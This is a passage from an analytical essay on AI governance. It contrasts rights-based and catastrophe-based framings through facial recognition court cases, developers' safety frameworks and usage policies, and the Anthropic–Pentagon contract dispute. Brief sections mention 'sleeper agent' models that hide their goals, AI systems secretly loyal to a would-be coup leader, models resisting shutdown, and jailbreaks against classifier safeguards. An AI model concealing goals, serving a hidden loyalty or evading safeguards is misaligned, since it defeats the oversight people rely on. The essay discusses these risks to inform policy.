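In both countries the law applied to the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, as most rights controls do. Whether it is proportionate to scan a face depends on who is on the watch list and why the police chose that street, and the developer usually knows neither. Public authorities also have duties that their suppliers do not. The Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police could not delegate its duty to consider equality.

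The strictest control is an outright ban, which the Just Security advocates support for some uses of facial recognition. A court usually judges one practice at a time, so a ban tends to come from legislators who decide that no safeguards could make a practice acceptable. For other uses, the law can require the deployer to write an impact assessment in advance, stating whom the system could harm and how. The EU's AI Act contains both kinds of rule. Loi and his colleagues list tools for such assessments among AlgorithmWatch's current work. South Wales Police had written an assessment, but it assumed that the force's scanning was lawful, so it missed the risks created by the force's own loose rules.

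A bias audit compares a system's results for different groups. One of the force's officers reviewed the people the software had flagged and saw no sign of bias. The judges said this was not enough, because he did not know the race or sex of everyone who had passed without an alert. The software had deleted their data to protect their privacy. The supplier also treated the precise contents of its training data as commercially sensitive. The force had a duty to check for bias but lacked much of the information it needed to do so. This is a weakness in putting the burden on deployers. The Home Office now proposes independent bias testing of any technology the police use.

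Notice matters because people cannot complain about a scan they never knew about. The Metropolitan Police generally announces deployments online and puts up signs near the cameras. Bridges said he saw no sign in Cardiff until he was close to the van. In human review, a person checks the software's result before anyone acts on it. The Court of Appeal did not accept human review as a substitute for testing the software, partly because people misidentify faces too. Thompson's experience also suggests that an officer may act on an alert even when he doubts it.

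If these controls fail, the victim can complain, sue or claim compensation. Thompson received a settlement. The Dutch government offered €30,000 to each parent who passed an initial check. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward and 33,335 of them had passed (DutchNews.nl, 2024), so the first payments alone would cost about €1 billion.

### Vague, slow and easy to escape?

Critics can say that nobody knows in advance what proportionality requires. In 2019 a lower court found South Wales Police's rules clear enough, and a year later the Court of Appeal disagreed on the same facts. A threshold of 50 casualties is far easier to apply. But the vagueness lies mostly in the balancing, while the legality requirement pushes authorities to write precise rules of their own. The Metropolitan Police's list of permitted uses is much more specific than anything South Wales Police had. Rights groups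 are also trying to make the standards more concrete. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that in June 2026 they sent the Home Office a list of the "minimum, necessary" protections they want in the new law.

The complaint about speed is harder to answer. Bridges waited more than two and a half years for his final judgment, and Thompson more than two for his. In the Netherlands, parents had lodged about 12,000 objections by September 2024 and the benefits agency had settled only 3,600, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). Simplifying the process led to mistaken payments. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites a newspaper investigation which found that the finance ministry had paid at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. At €30,000 each, that comes to at least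 €600 million. Rights advocates reply that this is why they want bans and assessments before use, and that a slow remedy is still better than none. The Dutch experience supports the argument for acting before use more than the argument for slow remedies, because compensation cannot restore the years that families spent separated from their children.

Rights controls also need someone to sue, and even a known company can be hard to reach if it is abroad. Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview AI, an American company with a searchable database of faces, £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data. The company was still fighting the case in the Court of Appeal in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company denies its technology monitors people's behaviour and says the deletion order could end its business.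 *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Privacy International, a campaign group, argued that selling to foreign police forces does not exempt the company. If the regulator wins, it will have a control over a developer as severe as blocking a model's release, but it would have no control over an anonymous attacker with a downloaded model. Advocates can fairly answer that most of the surveillance they object to comes from organisations that can be identified, such as police forces, ministries and supermarkets.

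This does not help with rare disasters, where the first complaint may come after a pandemic has begun. Loi and colleagues say that they take long-term risks seriously, and they argue that rights violations could lead indirectly to catastrophe by weakening democracy, which leaves society unable to coordinate against threats to its existence. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by misaligned AI, but they offer no estimate for any of the steps, so their argument lacks the same data that they criticise others for lacking. Functioning courts and parliaments would probably help a country respond to a pandemic, but they would do little to stop one person from starting it, and nothing in AlgorithmWatch's programme of impact assessments, research and investigations is designed to do so.

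## The case against choosing

Neither framing's usual controls would deal with both the lone attacker and the police watch list. Several writers think governments should stop treating the two framings as rivals. Some argue that the same failures cause both kinds of harm. Others argue that surveillance can itself lead to catastrophe, or that governments should spend less effort on controlling AI models and more on preparing society for their misuse.

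### Shared causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in TIME magazine, Brauner and Chan (2023) argue that AI's present and catastrophic harms share causes. Both had helped draft the one-sentence statement on extinction and collect its signatures. They were replying to the complaint that it distracted people from present harms, a claim that researchers have since tested in experiments. They blame much of both kinds of harm on two failures. Developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended, and competition rewards companies and public bodies that deploy systems early, with few checks and little accountability. For example, one health system meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most, but its software used past spending to measure need. Because less money had gone to Black patients' care, the software discriminated against them. Brauner and Chan expect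 the same failures to do far more damage as AI takes over economic and military decisions.

Competition and weak accountability matter in both hypothetical cases. An AI company may skip an expensive bioweapons filter because its rivals have none, and a police contractor may skip a bias check to win on price. Unreliable design matters more in the case of the lone attacker, who would get no help from a model that refused dangerous requests every time. The watch list does not depend on any fault in the model, and a more reliable model would compile a better list.

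Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, apply similar reasoning to research. They ask which definition of AI safety would be most useful, and propose one that covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Much technical work, such as making models harder to trick or studying their internal workings, helps equally against both. They also regard many predicted catastrophes as "scaled up" versions of harms that social researchers already study, such as damage to democratic processes. They therefore think AI companies should stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They worry that if safety means only preventing future catastrophe, companies can talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

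An obvious objection is that work on catastrophes would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, because every project would compete on how much harm it could be expected to prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophes would not win that competition. But somebody would still have to choose, by comparing a small chance of a pandemic with the certain imprisonment of an innocent man, and many rights advocates object to comparing them by expected harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that questions of power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of harm reduction. Edward Bridges won his case against South Wales Police on such a question, even though the judges thought the scanning had hardly affected him.

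### Testing the argument on particular controls

Brauner and Chan concede that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on extinction. How far the two overlap depends on the control.

Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are the most promising shared controls. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count both among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be. They say surprisingly little is known about how attackers actually use AI. The public AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so its contents depend on what the media choose to cover. With better incident reporting, developers could learn how someone got past a bioweapons filter, and a defence lawyer could learn that a face-matching system had misidentified someone before.

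Whether incident-reporting and whistleblower rules serve both aims depends on how legislators write them. If only mass-casualty events count as incidents, nobody has to report the false match. If the law protects only the employees of AI developers, it covers an engineer who knows that her company skipped a safety test, but probably not a police analyst who knows that a watch list is unlawful. A law that served both aims would have to define incidents more widely and also protect people who work for deployers.

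Independent audits can also serve both aims. Auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition, and Brauner and Chan hope audits could catch systems that evade human control. The two kinds of audit would need different tests and mostly different experts, but one law could give both groups of experts access to a developer's systems. Such access would have helped South Wales Police, whose supplier would not disclose the precise contents of its training data.

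Brauner and Chan also want governments to monitor who is using large amounts of computing power and for what. Such monitoring could reveal that a company is training a very powerful model, but it would do little about the watch list, because sorting posts and photographs takes comparatively little computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that monitoring would work for long, even against dangerous models, because training keeps getting cheaper.

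Identity checks and user monitoring can put the two aims in conflict. To find the lone attacker, a company has to know who is asking its model about pathogens and what else they have asked. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a chatbot with access to a user's web search history, which might help it judge whether a request was malicious. That access would also give the company a detailed record of other users' private interests.

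Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one biology request in a million is malicious. A filter catches every malicious request but also flags one innocent request in a thousand. Out of ten million requests, it would flag 10 malicious ones and about 10,000 innocent ones. If the company only refuses to answer, a virologist loses an afternoon. If it passes the names to the police, it creates a watch list on which about 999 of every 1,000 entries are mistakes.

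Fear of attacks has led to more surveillance before. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that dynamite terrorism helped drive the growth of FBI surveillance. The US government later proposed mandatory backdoors in encryption software so that it could always read private messages. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions on encryption, which now protects online banking and shopping.

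But monitoring can also protect rights. OpenAI was able to ban accounts used to debug a tool for spotting human rights demonstrations only because it could see how they were using ChatGPT. A complete ban on monitoring would also have protected those users. Monitoring conflicts with rights most when a company collects everyone's identity, keeps the records for years and shares them freely with the state, and much less when it checks identities only for the most dangerous kinds of help, deletes innocent requests quickly and requires a court order before handing over a name.

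### From surveillance to lasting tyranny

Mass surveillance violates the rights of the people under it, and it may also help a ruler to stay in power permanently. If so, it belongs on both lists. The argument has several steps:

1. AI makes it much cheaper to watch a whole population.
2. A government that faces protests buys the technology, and protests decline.
3. The government's purchases help AI companies to improve their products.
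4. Leaders replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them.
5. They seize power, or refuse to give it up, and strikes and mutinies no longer work against them.
6. AI systems keep the regime in place indefinitely.

There is evidence for the first three steps. For the first, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a "dramatic reduction" in the cost and labour of surveillance at scale. The best evidence for the second and third comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of social unrest with government contracts, covering 9,267 instances of unrest and nearly 3 million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. It found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy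 emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and adds to the country's capacity for innovation.

China was already authoritarian, so the study shows AI helping a regime keep control, not turning a democracy into a dictatorship. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that democratic governments have also greatly increased their spending on AI surveillance. Some early effects may be similar, as when the prospect of face scanning kept Silkie Carlo away from a demonstration in London. But she could challenge the police in court, and British ministers can still lose elections.

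The last three steps are conjecture. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) sets them out in most detail. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their jobs and remove this check. A ruler might not need to replace everyone, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that this would require AI far more capable than the systems of the time, and better than the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and strategy. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no ruler has replaced an army or a civil service with it.

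Davidson and colleagues' worry about AI systems secretly loyal to one person has some experimental support, since researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. The weakest part of the conjecture is the claim that a regime could last forever. Davidson and colleagues note that other countries might be able to stop a regime that controlled only one state from entrenching itself.

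Surveillance is also only one possible route to political power. Davidson and colleagues count the heads of leading AI companies among the people most likely to stage a coup, and these executives would not necessarily need a surveillance state first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company might gain political power without intending to, if a government came to depend on its systems for critical operations.

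The argument therefore gives people who worry about catastrophe a reason to restrict mass surveillance now, while courts and voters can still limit it, even though nobody can put a death toll on it. It gives them much less reason to act on the rest of the rights list. A biased hiring program can harm thousands of people without making tyranny more likely, and on this view a supermarket's cameras are less dangerous than a secret police force's.

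It also complicates the case for keeping powerful models in few hands. Fewer copies mean fewer chances for a lone attacker, but exclusive access to the best AI is one of the main dangers Davidson and colleagues describe. They suggest sharing access among several independent institutions, a much smaller group than the general public. They also suggest that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that developers include rules against helping with coups in their government contracts. Some people, however, think only the government should decide which lawful uses to allow.

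### Resilience before control of models

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the assumption that safety depends mainly on restraining AI models. They announced a new research organisation, STABL, and placed its outlook on a chart of how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the slowness of institutions to change. Many AI executives take the first much more seriously than the second, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down. People with the opposite priorities defend existing institutions and try to limit AI's adoption. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both seriously. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risk.

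Resilience here means a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain a capability. Nuclear nonproliferation is at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They estimate that restrictions on leading models can delay wide access to similar capabilities by a few months at most. If a country relies on those restrictions alone, a leak or a cheaper training method could leave it exposed.

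To prevent a biological attack, they would focus on what an attacker needs besides information. Governments could require better screening of synthetic DNA orders, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find gaps in these defences. These measures would work equally well against an attacker who didn't use AI. Their model is cybersecurity, where internet worms led to better patching and rewards for reporting flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful. Teenagers brought down major shopping sites, and many schools and hospitals still have weak defences.

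*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that capability tests before release predict risk poorly, because harm also depends on how people use a model and on the society around it. The framework would assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI.

It is unclear whether resilience is still neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience". That is a very large sum, but committing it does not yet protect anyone. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is spreading through American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it.

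The more serious problem is that a new vaccine or a repaired power grid may take much longer than the few months of delay that restrictions can provide, and in a pandemic many people could die before a response took effect. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also admit that the US federal government is bad at the patient coordination that resilience requires. A biosecurity programme can combine the two approaches. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers the governance of AI models as well as DNA screening, disease monitoring and emergency response.

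Resilience measures still leave a conflict over surveillance, because tracking who buys dangerous materials requires checking identities. But this tracking affects far fewer people than monitoring every chatbot user, which is a good reason to prefer it where it works.

The approach helps least against the police watch list. The resilience programme in *AI as Normal Technology* includes protecting democracy and a free press, and both would help to expose an abusive list. But Kapoor and Narayanan rely on the government to pass laws, provide funds and coordinate defenders, and here the government may be the misuser. The people on the list need someone with the power to stop the police from using it.

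## Company policies: what is tested and what is only forbidden

An AI company has some of that power, because it can refuse to serve the police force or its contractor. The largest developers explain when they would refuse in a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with their models. They also publish a frontier safety framework, which describes the severe risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. A developer may change or delay a release because of a harm listed in the framework, before anyone has misused the model, but if the harm is listed only in the usage policy, the developer usually has to catch a customer breaking the policy before it acts.

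Anthropic's framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July 2026. The company's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for California's law and the EU's code of practice, but still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is 3.1, which the company's *Frontier Safety* page dates to 17 April 2026.

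### Which harms have a threshold

Anthropic reserves its framework for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and research on social impacts. The framework has two thresholds specifically for misuse, both about chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to develop a new weapon that might do as much damage as Covid-19. The remaining thresholds concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.

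OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's law sets a much lower threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The table compares the three frameworks with Anthropic's usage policy. A threshold means the developer has to test, before release, whether the model crosses it.

| Harm | Anthropic threshold | OpenAI threshold | Google DeepMind threshold | Anthropic usage policy |
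|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Chemical and biological only | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under research | Yes | Ban |
| Cyberattack | None; covered in a separate document for California's law | Yes | Yes | Ban, except for authorised security work |
| Manipulation | None | None since April 2025 | Yes, since September 2025 | Ban on deceptive campaigns |
| Mass surveillance | None | None | None | Ban on tracking people without consent |
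| Biometric identification | None | None | None | Ban on facial recognition without consent |
| Discriminatory decisions | None | None | None | Ban, plus human review of some decisions |

OpenAI and Google have rules for customers too, and by the end of 2025 these also restricted some covert tracking and biometric identification.

Anthropic assesses cyberattacks, though its own framework leaves them out. The compliance framework it wrote for California's law covers cyber offence and all four kinds of CBRN weapon. The law therefore covers some dangers missing from the company's own framework, but not surveillance.

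Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using its model, Claude, to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest. It also bars them from tracking people without consent through their movements, online activity or associations, and gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. The ban applies to data that someone else collected earlier and to building tools for such tracking. A contractor who had Claude compile a watch list of protesters would clearly break it, unless Anthropic had agreed different terms with a government customer, which the policy allows. An earlier Anthropic policy already prohibited facial recognition, covert tracking and predictive policing.

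The rules on discrimination are less demanding in practice. Anthropic forbids discrimination based on race, gender, disability and other protected attributes. For decisions about matters such as credit, housing and jobs, a qualified person must also review Claude's recommendation, and the customer must tell the person affected that AI was involved. Neither requirement tests for bias, and a recruiter who reviews one application at a time could easily miss that the program rejects women more often than men.

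### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

The companies disagree most plainly about manipulation. OpenAI's original framework, from late 2023, tracked persuasion as a risk alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous models. The company removed persuasion from the tracked risks in April 2025, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in its headline.

The framework excludes persuasion on the grounds that it does not meet the criteria for inclusion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must meet every criterion, including measurability, severity and novelty. Persuasion most likely fails on severity. A propaganda campaign that swings an election may do lasting political damage without killing thousands of people or destroying hundreds of billions of dollars. Propaganda is also old, although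 writing a separate persuasive argument for each of a million voters would be new.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company will handle persuasion outside that framework, through its Model Spec (a document about how its models should behave), restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may stop a good deal of manipulation, but none of them requires OpenAI to measure how persuasive a model is before releasing it.

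Google DeepMind (2025) made the opposite change five months later, adding a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework on 22 September. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. A company representative told Axios that Google had developed new tests, some with human participants.

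Google DeepMind (2026) describes how such a test works. Researchers recruit people and record their attitudes on a subject. They randomly assign each person to a group without AI, a group with a model they explicitly steer, or a group with a model they do not explicitly steer. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and check whether behaviour has changed. They compare the results with those of the group without AI to see what effect the model had. They assess both how well the model manipulates people and how readily it tries to.

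Google still calls this threshold exploratory, but the work weakens any suggestion that persuasion can't be measured. The two companies seem to differ more about what counts as severe. OpenAI looks for casualties or economic losses on an enormous scale, while Google's definition can apply when a model changes what many people believe and do, even if no one translates the result into deaths or dollars. Google's approach fits more naturally with a rights framing, in which a person manipulated by a chatbot over a medical or financial decision has a complaint even if nobody dies.

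When a company addresses a harm through usage rules, the protection can also change whenever the company revises those rules. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) compares Anthropic's old and new policies. Anthropic added a ban on seeding search engines and AI systems with content from networks of supposedly independent sites, but dropped a blanket ban on targeting voters with personalised messages based on their individual profiles or data. Campaigns still may not deceive voters, but it is now less clear whether the rules forbid a truthful message that exploits what a campaign knows about someone's fears.

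### What follows when a model crosses a threshold

A developer first has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it often acts before it is sure. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger CBRN protections for its most advanced model without having established that the model needed them. It wanted them ready in time and expected to improve them through use. OpenAI was similarly unsure in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached that conclusion only the night before.

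The developer then adds safeguards. For the lower chemical and biological threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first version, allow exemptions for trusted users, and pay outsiders who find jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its restrictions. It also promises security measures that make the model's weights harder to steal.

Anthropic (2026) reproduces the company's 2024 plan for combining these safeguards. Access controls would depend on who was using the model. Classifiers would check requests and answers in real time and could interrupt an answer. A slower system would then look for anything they missed. In that system, a small, cheap model would scan the text and pass suspicious passages to a stronger one. If someone found a new jailbreak, staff would try to patch it and retrain the classifiers.

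OpenAI has two capability levels, High and Critical. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating for biological or chemical capabilities triggers security controls and, before external release, safeguards against misuse. The post also criticises the company for not having worked out how it would respond to a Critical rating. This gap became important when OpenAI could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The company has since released Astra models to the public, so the warning did not permanently bar release.

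Every three to six months, Anthropic staff write a Risk Report, in which they have to explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide what to deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, have to approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers models capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that readers would need to assess the danger. The Trust can ask for a review at other times.

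No part of this process triggers an automatic halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with its own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not follow alone. It argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic still promises delays in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model, is clearly ahead of its competitors, and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

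Google's framework has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes the stricter security standard in the latest version but finds the new governance section thin and says it leaves too much to the company's judgement. A threshold therefore requires a company to look for a danger and explain what it did about it, which is still more than any of the three frameworks requires for surveillance.

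### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known access restriction of 2026 addressed a harm for which its framework has no threshold. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

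The reasoning was typical of catastrophe framing, since one criminal with the model might have done irreversible damage, while most legitimate customers could wait. Anthropic could give defenders a head start by choosing customers in advance, and it would not have to judge from each request whether it came from an attacker or a security researcher, whose questions may look the same.

The effect of the restriction is less clear. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Ordinary customers waited about two months for a model of the same class, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months may be long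 enough for a browser maker to fix the worst flaws, but it is a short time for a hospital to repair its computers.

Anthropic still sorts customers by purpose. Security researchers and life scientists can apply to its verification programmes for less restrictive safeguards. A company could do the same for surveillance by checking a customer's identity and legal authority before letting a model match faces or compile profiles, but none of the three frameworks requires this.

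### What follows when a customer breaks a rule

Suppose the police contractor ignores Anthropic's policy and uploads protesters' posts to Claude. The model may refuse, or a real-time safeguard may block the answer. Anthropic does not treat a block as proof of a violation, which is sensible because a journalist investigating the police might upload the same posts. Its Safeguards Team also monitors product use and can investigate suspicious accounts. Misuse is easier to detect if the contractor states its purpose openly than if it splits the work into routine tasks such as sorting names and removing duplicates.

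Anthropic now needs less evidence to sanction a customer. Until November 2026, its policy provided for sanctions if it learned that a customer had broken a rule. As Rijo points out, the new version requires only that Anthropic suspect a violation. Anthropic can then warn the customer or limit, slow, suspend or end their access. Acting on suspicion could protect the people on the watch list sooner, but it also gives less protection to customers whom Anthropic wrongly suspects. A human rights group that collects evidence about protests, for example, might look much like the contractor.

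Enforcement can also involve biometric data. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, Anthropic may ask users it has flagged for an identity document and a selfie. Persona, an outside company, turns the selfie into a map of the face to compare with the document. Enforcing a rule against identifying people by their faces without permission therefore now depends partly on a company that stores faces. This check is very different from scanning crowds in the street, because users know about it and can refuse it by giving up the service.

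If Anthropic closes the contractor's account, the public may learn of it from a threat report, which describes misuse a developer has detected. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company drew on new patterns of misuse in surveillance, weapons development and influence operations over the previous year. Anthropic had found state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The policy already prohibited this, but Anthropic gathered the scattered rules into one section.

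A threat report may help other developers recognise the same scheme, but it does much less for the protesters. Anthropic promises to report child sexual abuse material to the authorities, but its surveillance rules contain no similar promise, and when the customer works for the police, it is unclear whom the company would tell. The protesters receive no notice under those rules and have no role in the decision. The contractor loses an account and can look for another supplier.

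Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so people could download a model and run it on their own computers. Meta's usage policy could forbid a use, but the company could not monitor these users or close their accounts. A developer that publishes weights has its last practical chance to prevent misuse before release, and if it has banned a use without testing for it, it has little information to act on.

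### Is surveillance forbidden but not measured?

Companies have done some testing related to surveillance, so the claim that they forbid it but never measure it is too strong if taken literally. In 2023 OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V, a model that could interpret images, would refuse to identify people in photographs. It published the results in the model's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic states on its *Voluntary Commitments* page that it tests for misuse covered by its usage policy, though its examples are fraud and inciting violence.

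Outsiders have measured more directly whether models will assist with surveillance. Hussain and Vincent's work on ChatGPT showed that such tests can be done for very little money. Threat reports show what some customers tried, but not how common such attempts are, because a developer can describe only the misuse it noticed, and it is less likely to notice a careful police contractor than a clumsy one.

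The ban also seems to have affected some customers. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relays a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by Anthropic's restrictions in 2025, which suggests that the ban was enforced.

No surveillance result has a fixed consequence in the three frameworks. If a new model gives much better help with a pathogen, Anthropic has to consider whether the model has crossed a threshold, strengthen the safeguards and account for its decision. If the same model complies with twice as many requests to compile watch lists as its predecessor, staff may well retrain it, but the framework does not require them to do anything.

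This difference has a practical reason. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons depend on expertise that few people have, and a model is dangerous when it can supply that expertise. A surveillance threshold based on whether a model could compile a watch list at all would catch nearly every chatbot. AI matters here mainly because it makes surveillance cheaper, so a more useful threshold would measure how many analysts a model could replace, and at what price, in tracking a city's population.

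Such a threshold could justify stronger checks on customers before a company sells them large amounts of access. But governments are the customers most likely to want to track a whole city, and they can ask for an exception.

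## Can a government be the misuser? The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense asked Anthropic for the right to use its models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled the company a risk to national security. The dispute is about who counts as a misuser. People who reason from catastrophe tend to picture an outsider who evades the rules, such as a terrorist or a criminal hacker, while people who reason from rights often picture an authority using powers it already has, such as the police who scanned faces in Cardiff and London.

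Anderljung and Hazell's definition of misuse requires intent and harm but does not mention the law, so a government could misuse AI without breaking the law. Many officials would object that a supplier should not call a lawful use misuse. But it may be unclear whether a use is lawful until a court rules on it, and in the meantime the user's own lawyers decide. South Wales Police, for example, believed its face scanning was lawful until the Court of Appeal found otherwise. The EU's AI Act does not settle the question for national security uses, because it exempts them.

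### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, under a looser usage policy than the public one. By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

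Only the contract enforced these two limits. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the monitor could not block anything. By contrast, a police contractor using the commercial service might trigger a filter or lose its account.

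The arrangement caused little trouble for a long time. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn they discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits.

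### The ultimatum and the label

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that these threats contradicted each other, since the Pentagon would be treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

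Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Michael was the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company and written the risk assessment against it.

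The Pentagon had invoked two different statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures under one statute later that month. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) records. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

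### Two rulings under two statutes

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The government conceded that he had no authority to stop military suppliers from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

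On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The two rulings differ partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin applied Section 3252 of Title 10, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read it as aimed at covert acts and thought that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not qualify. The panel applied Section 4713 of Title 41, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

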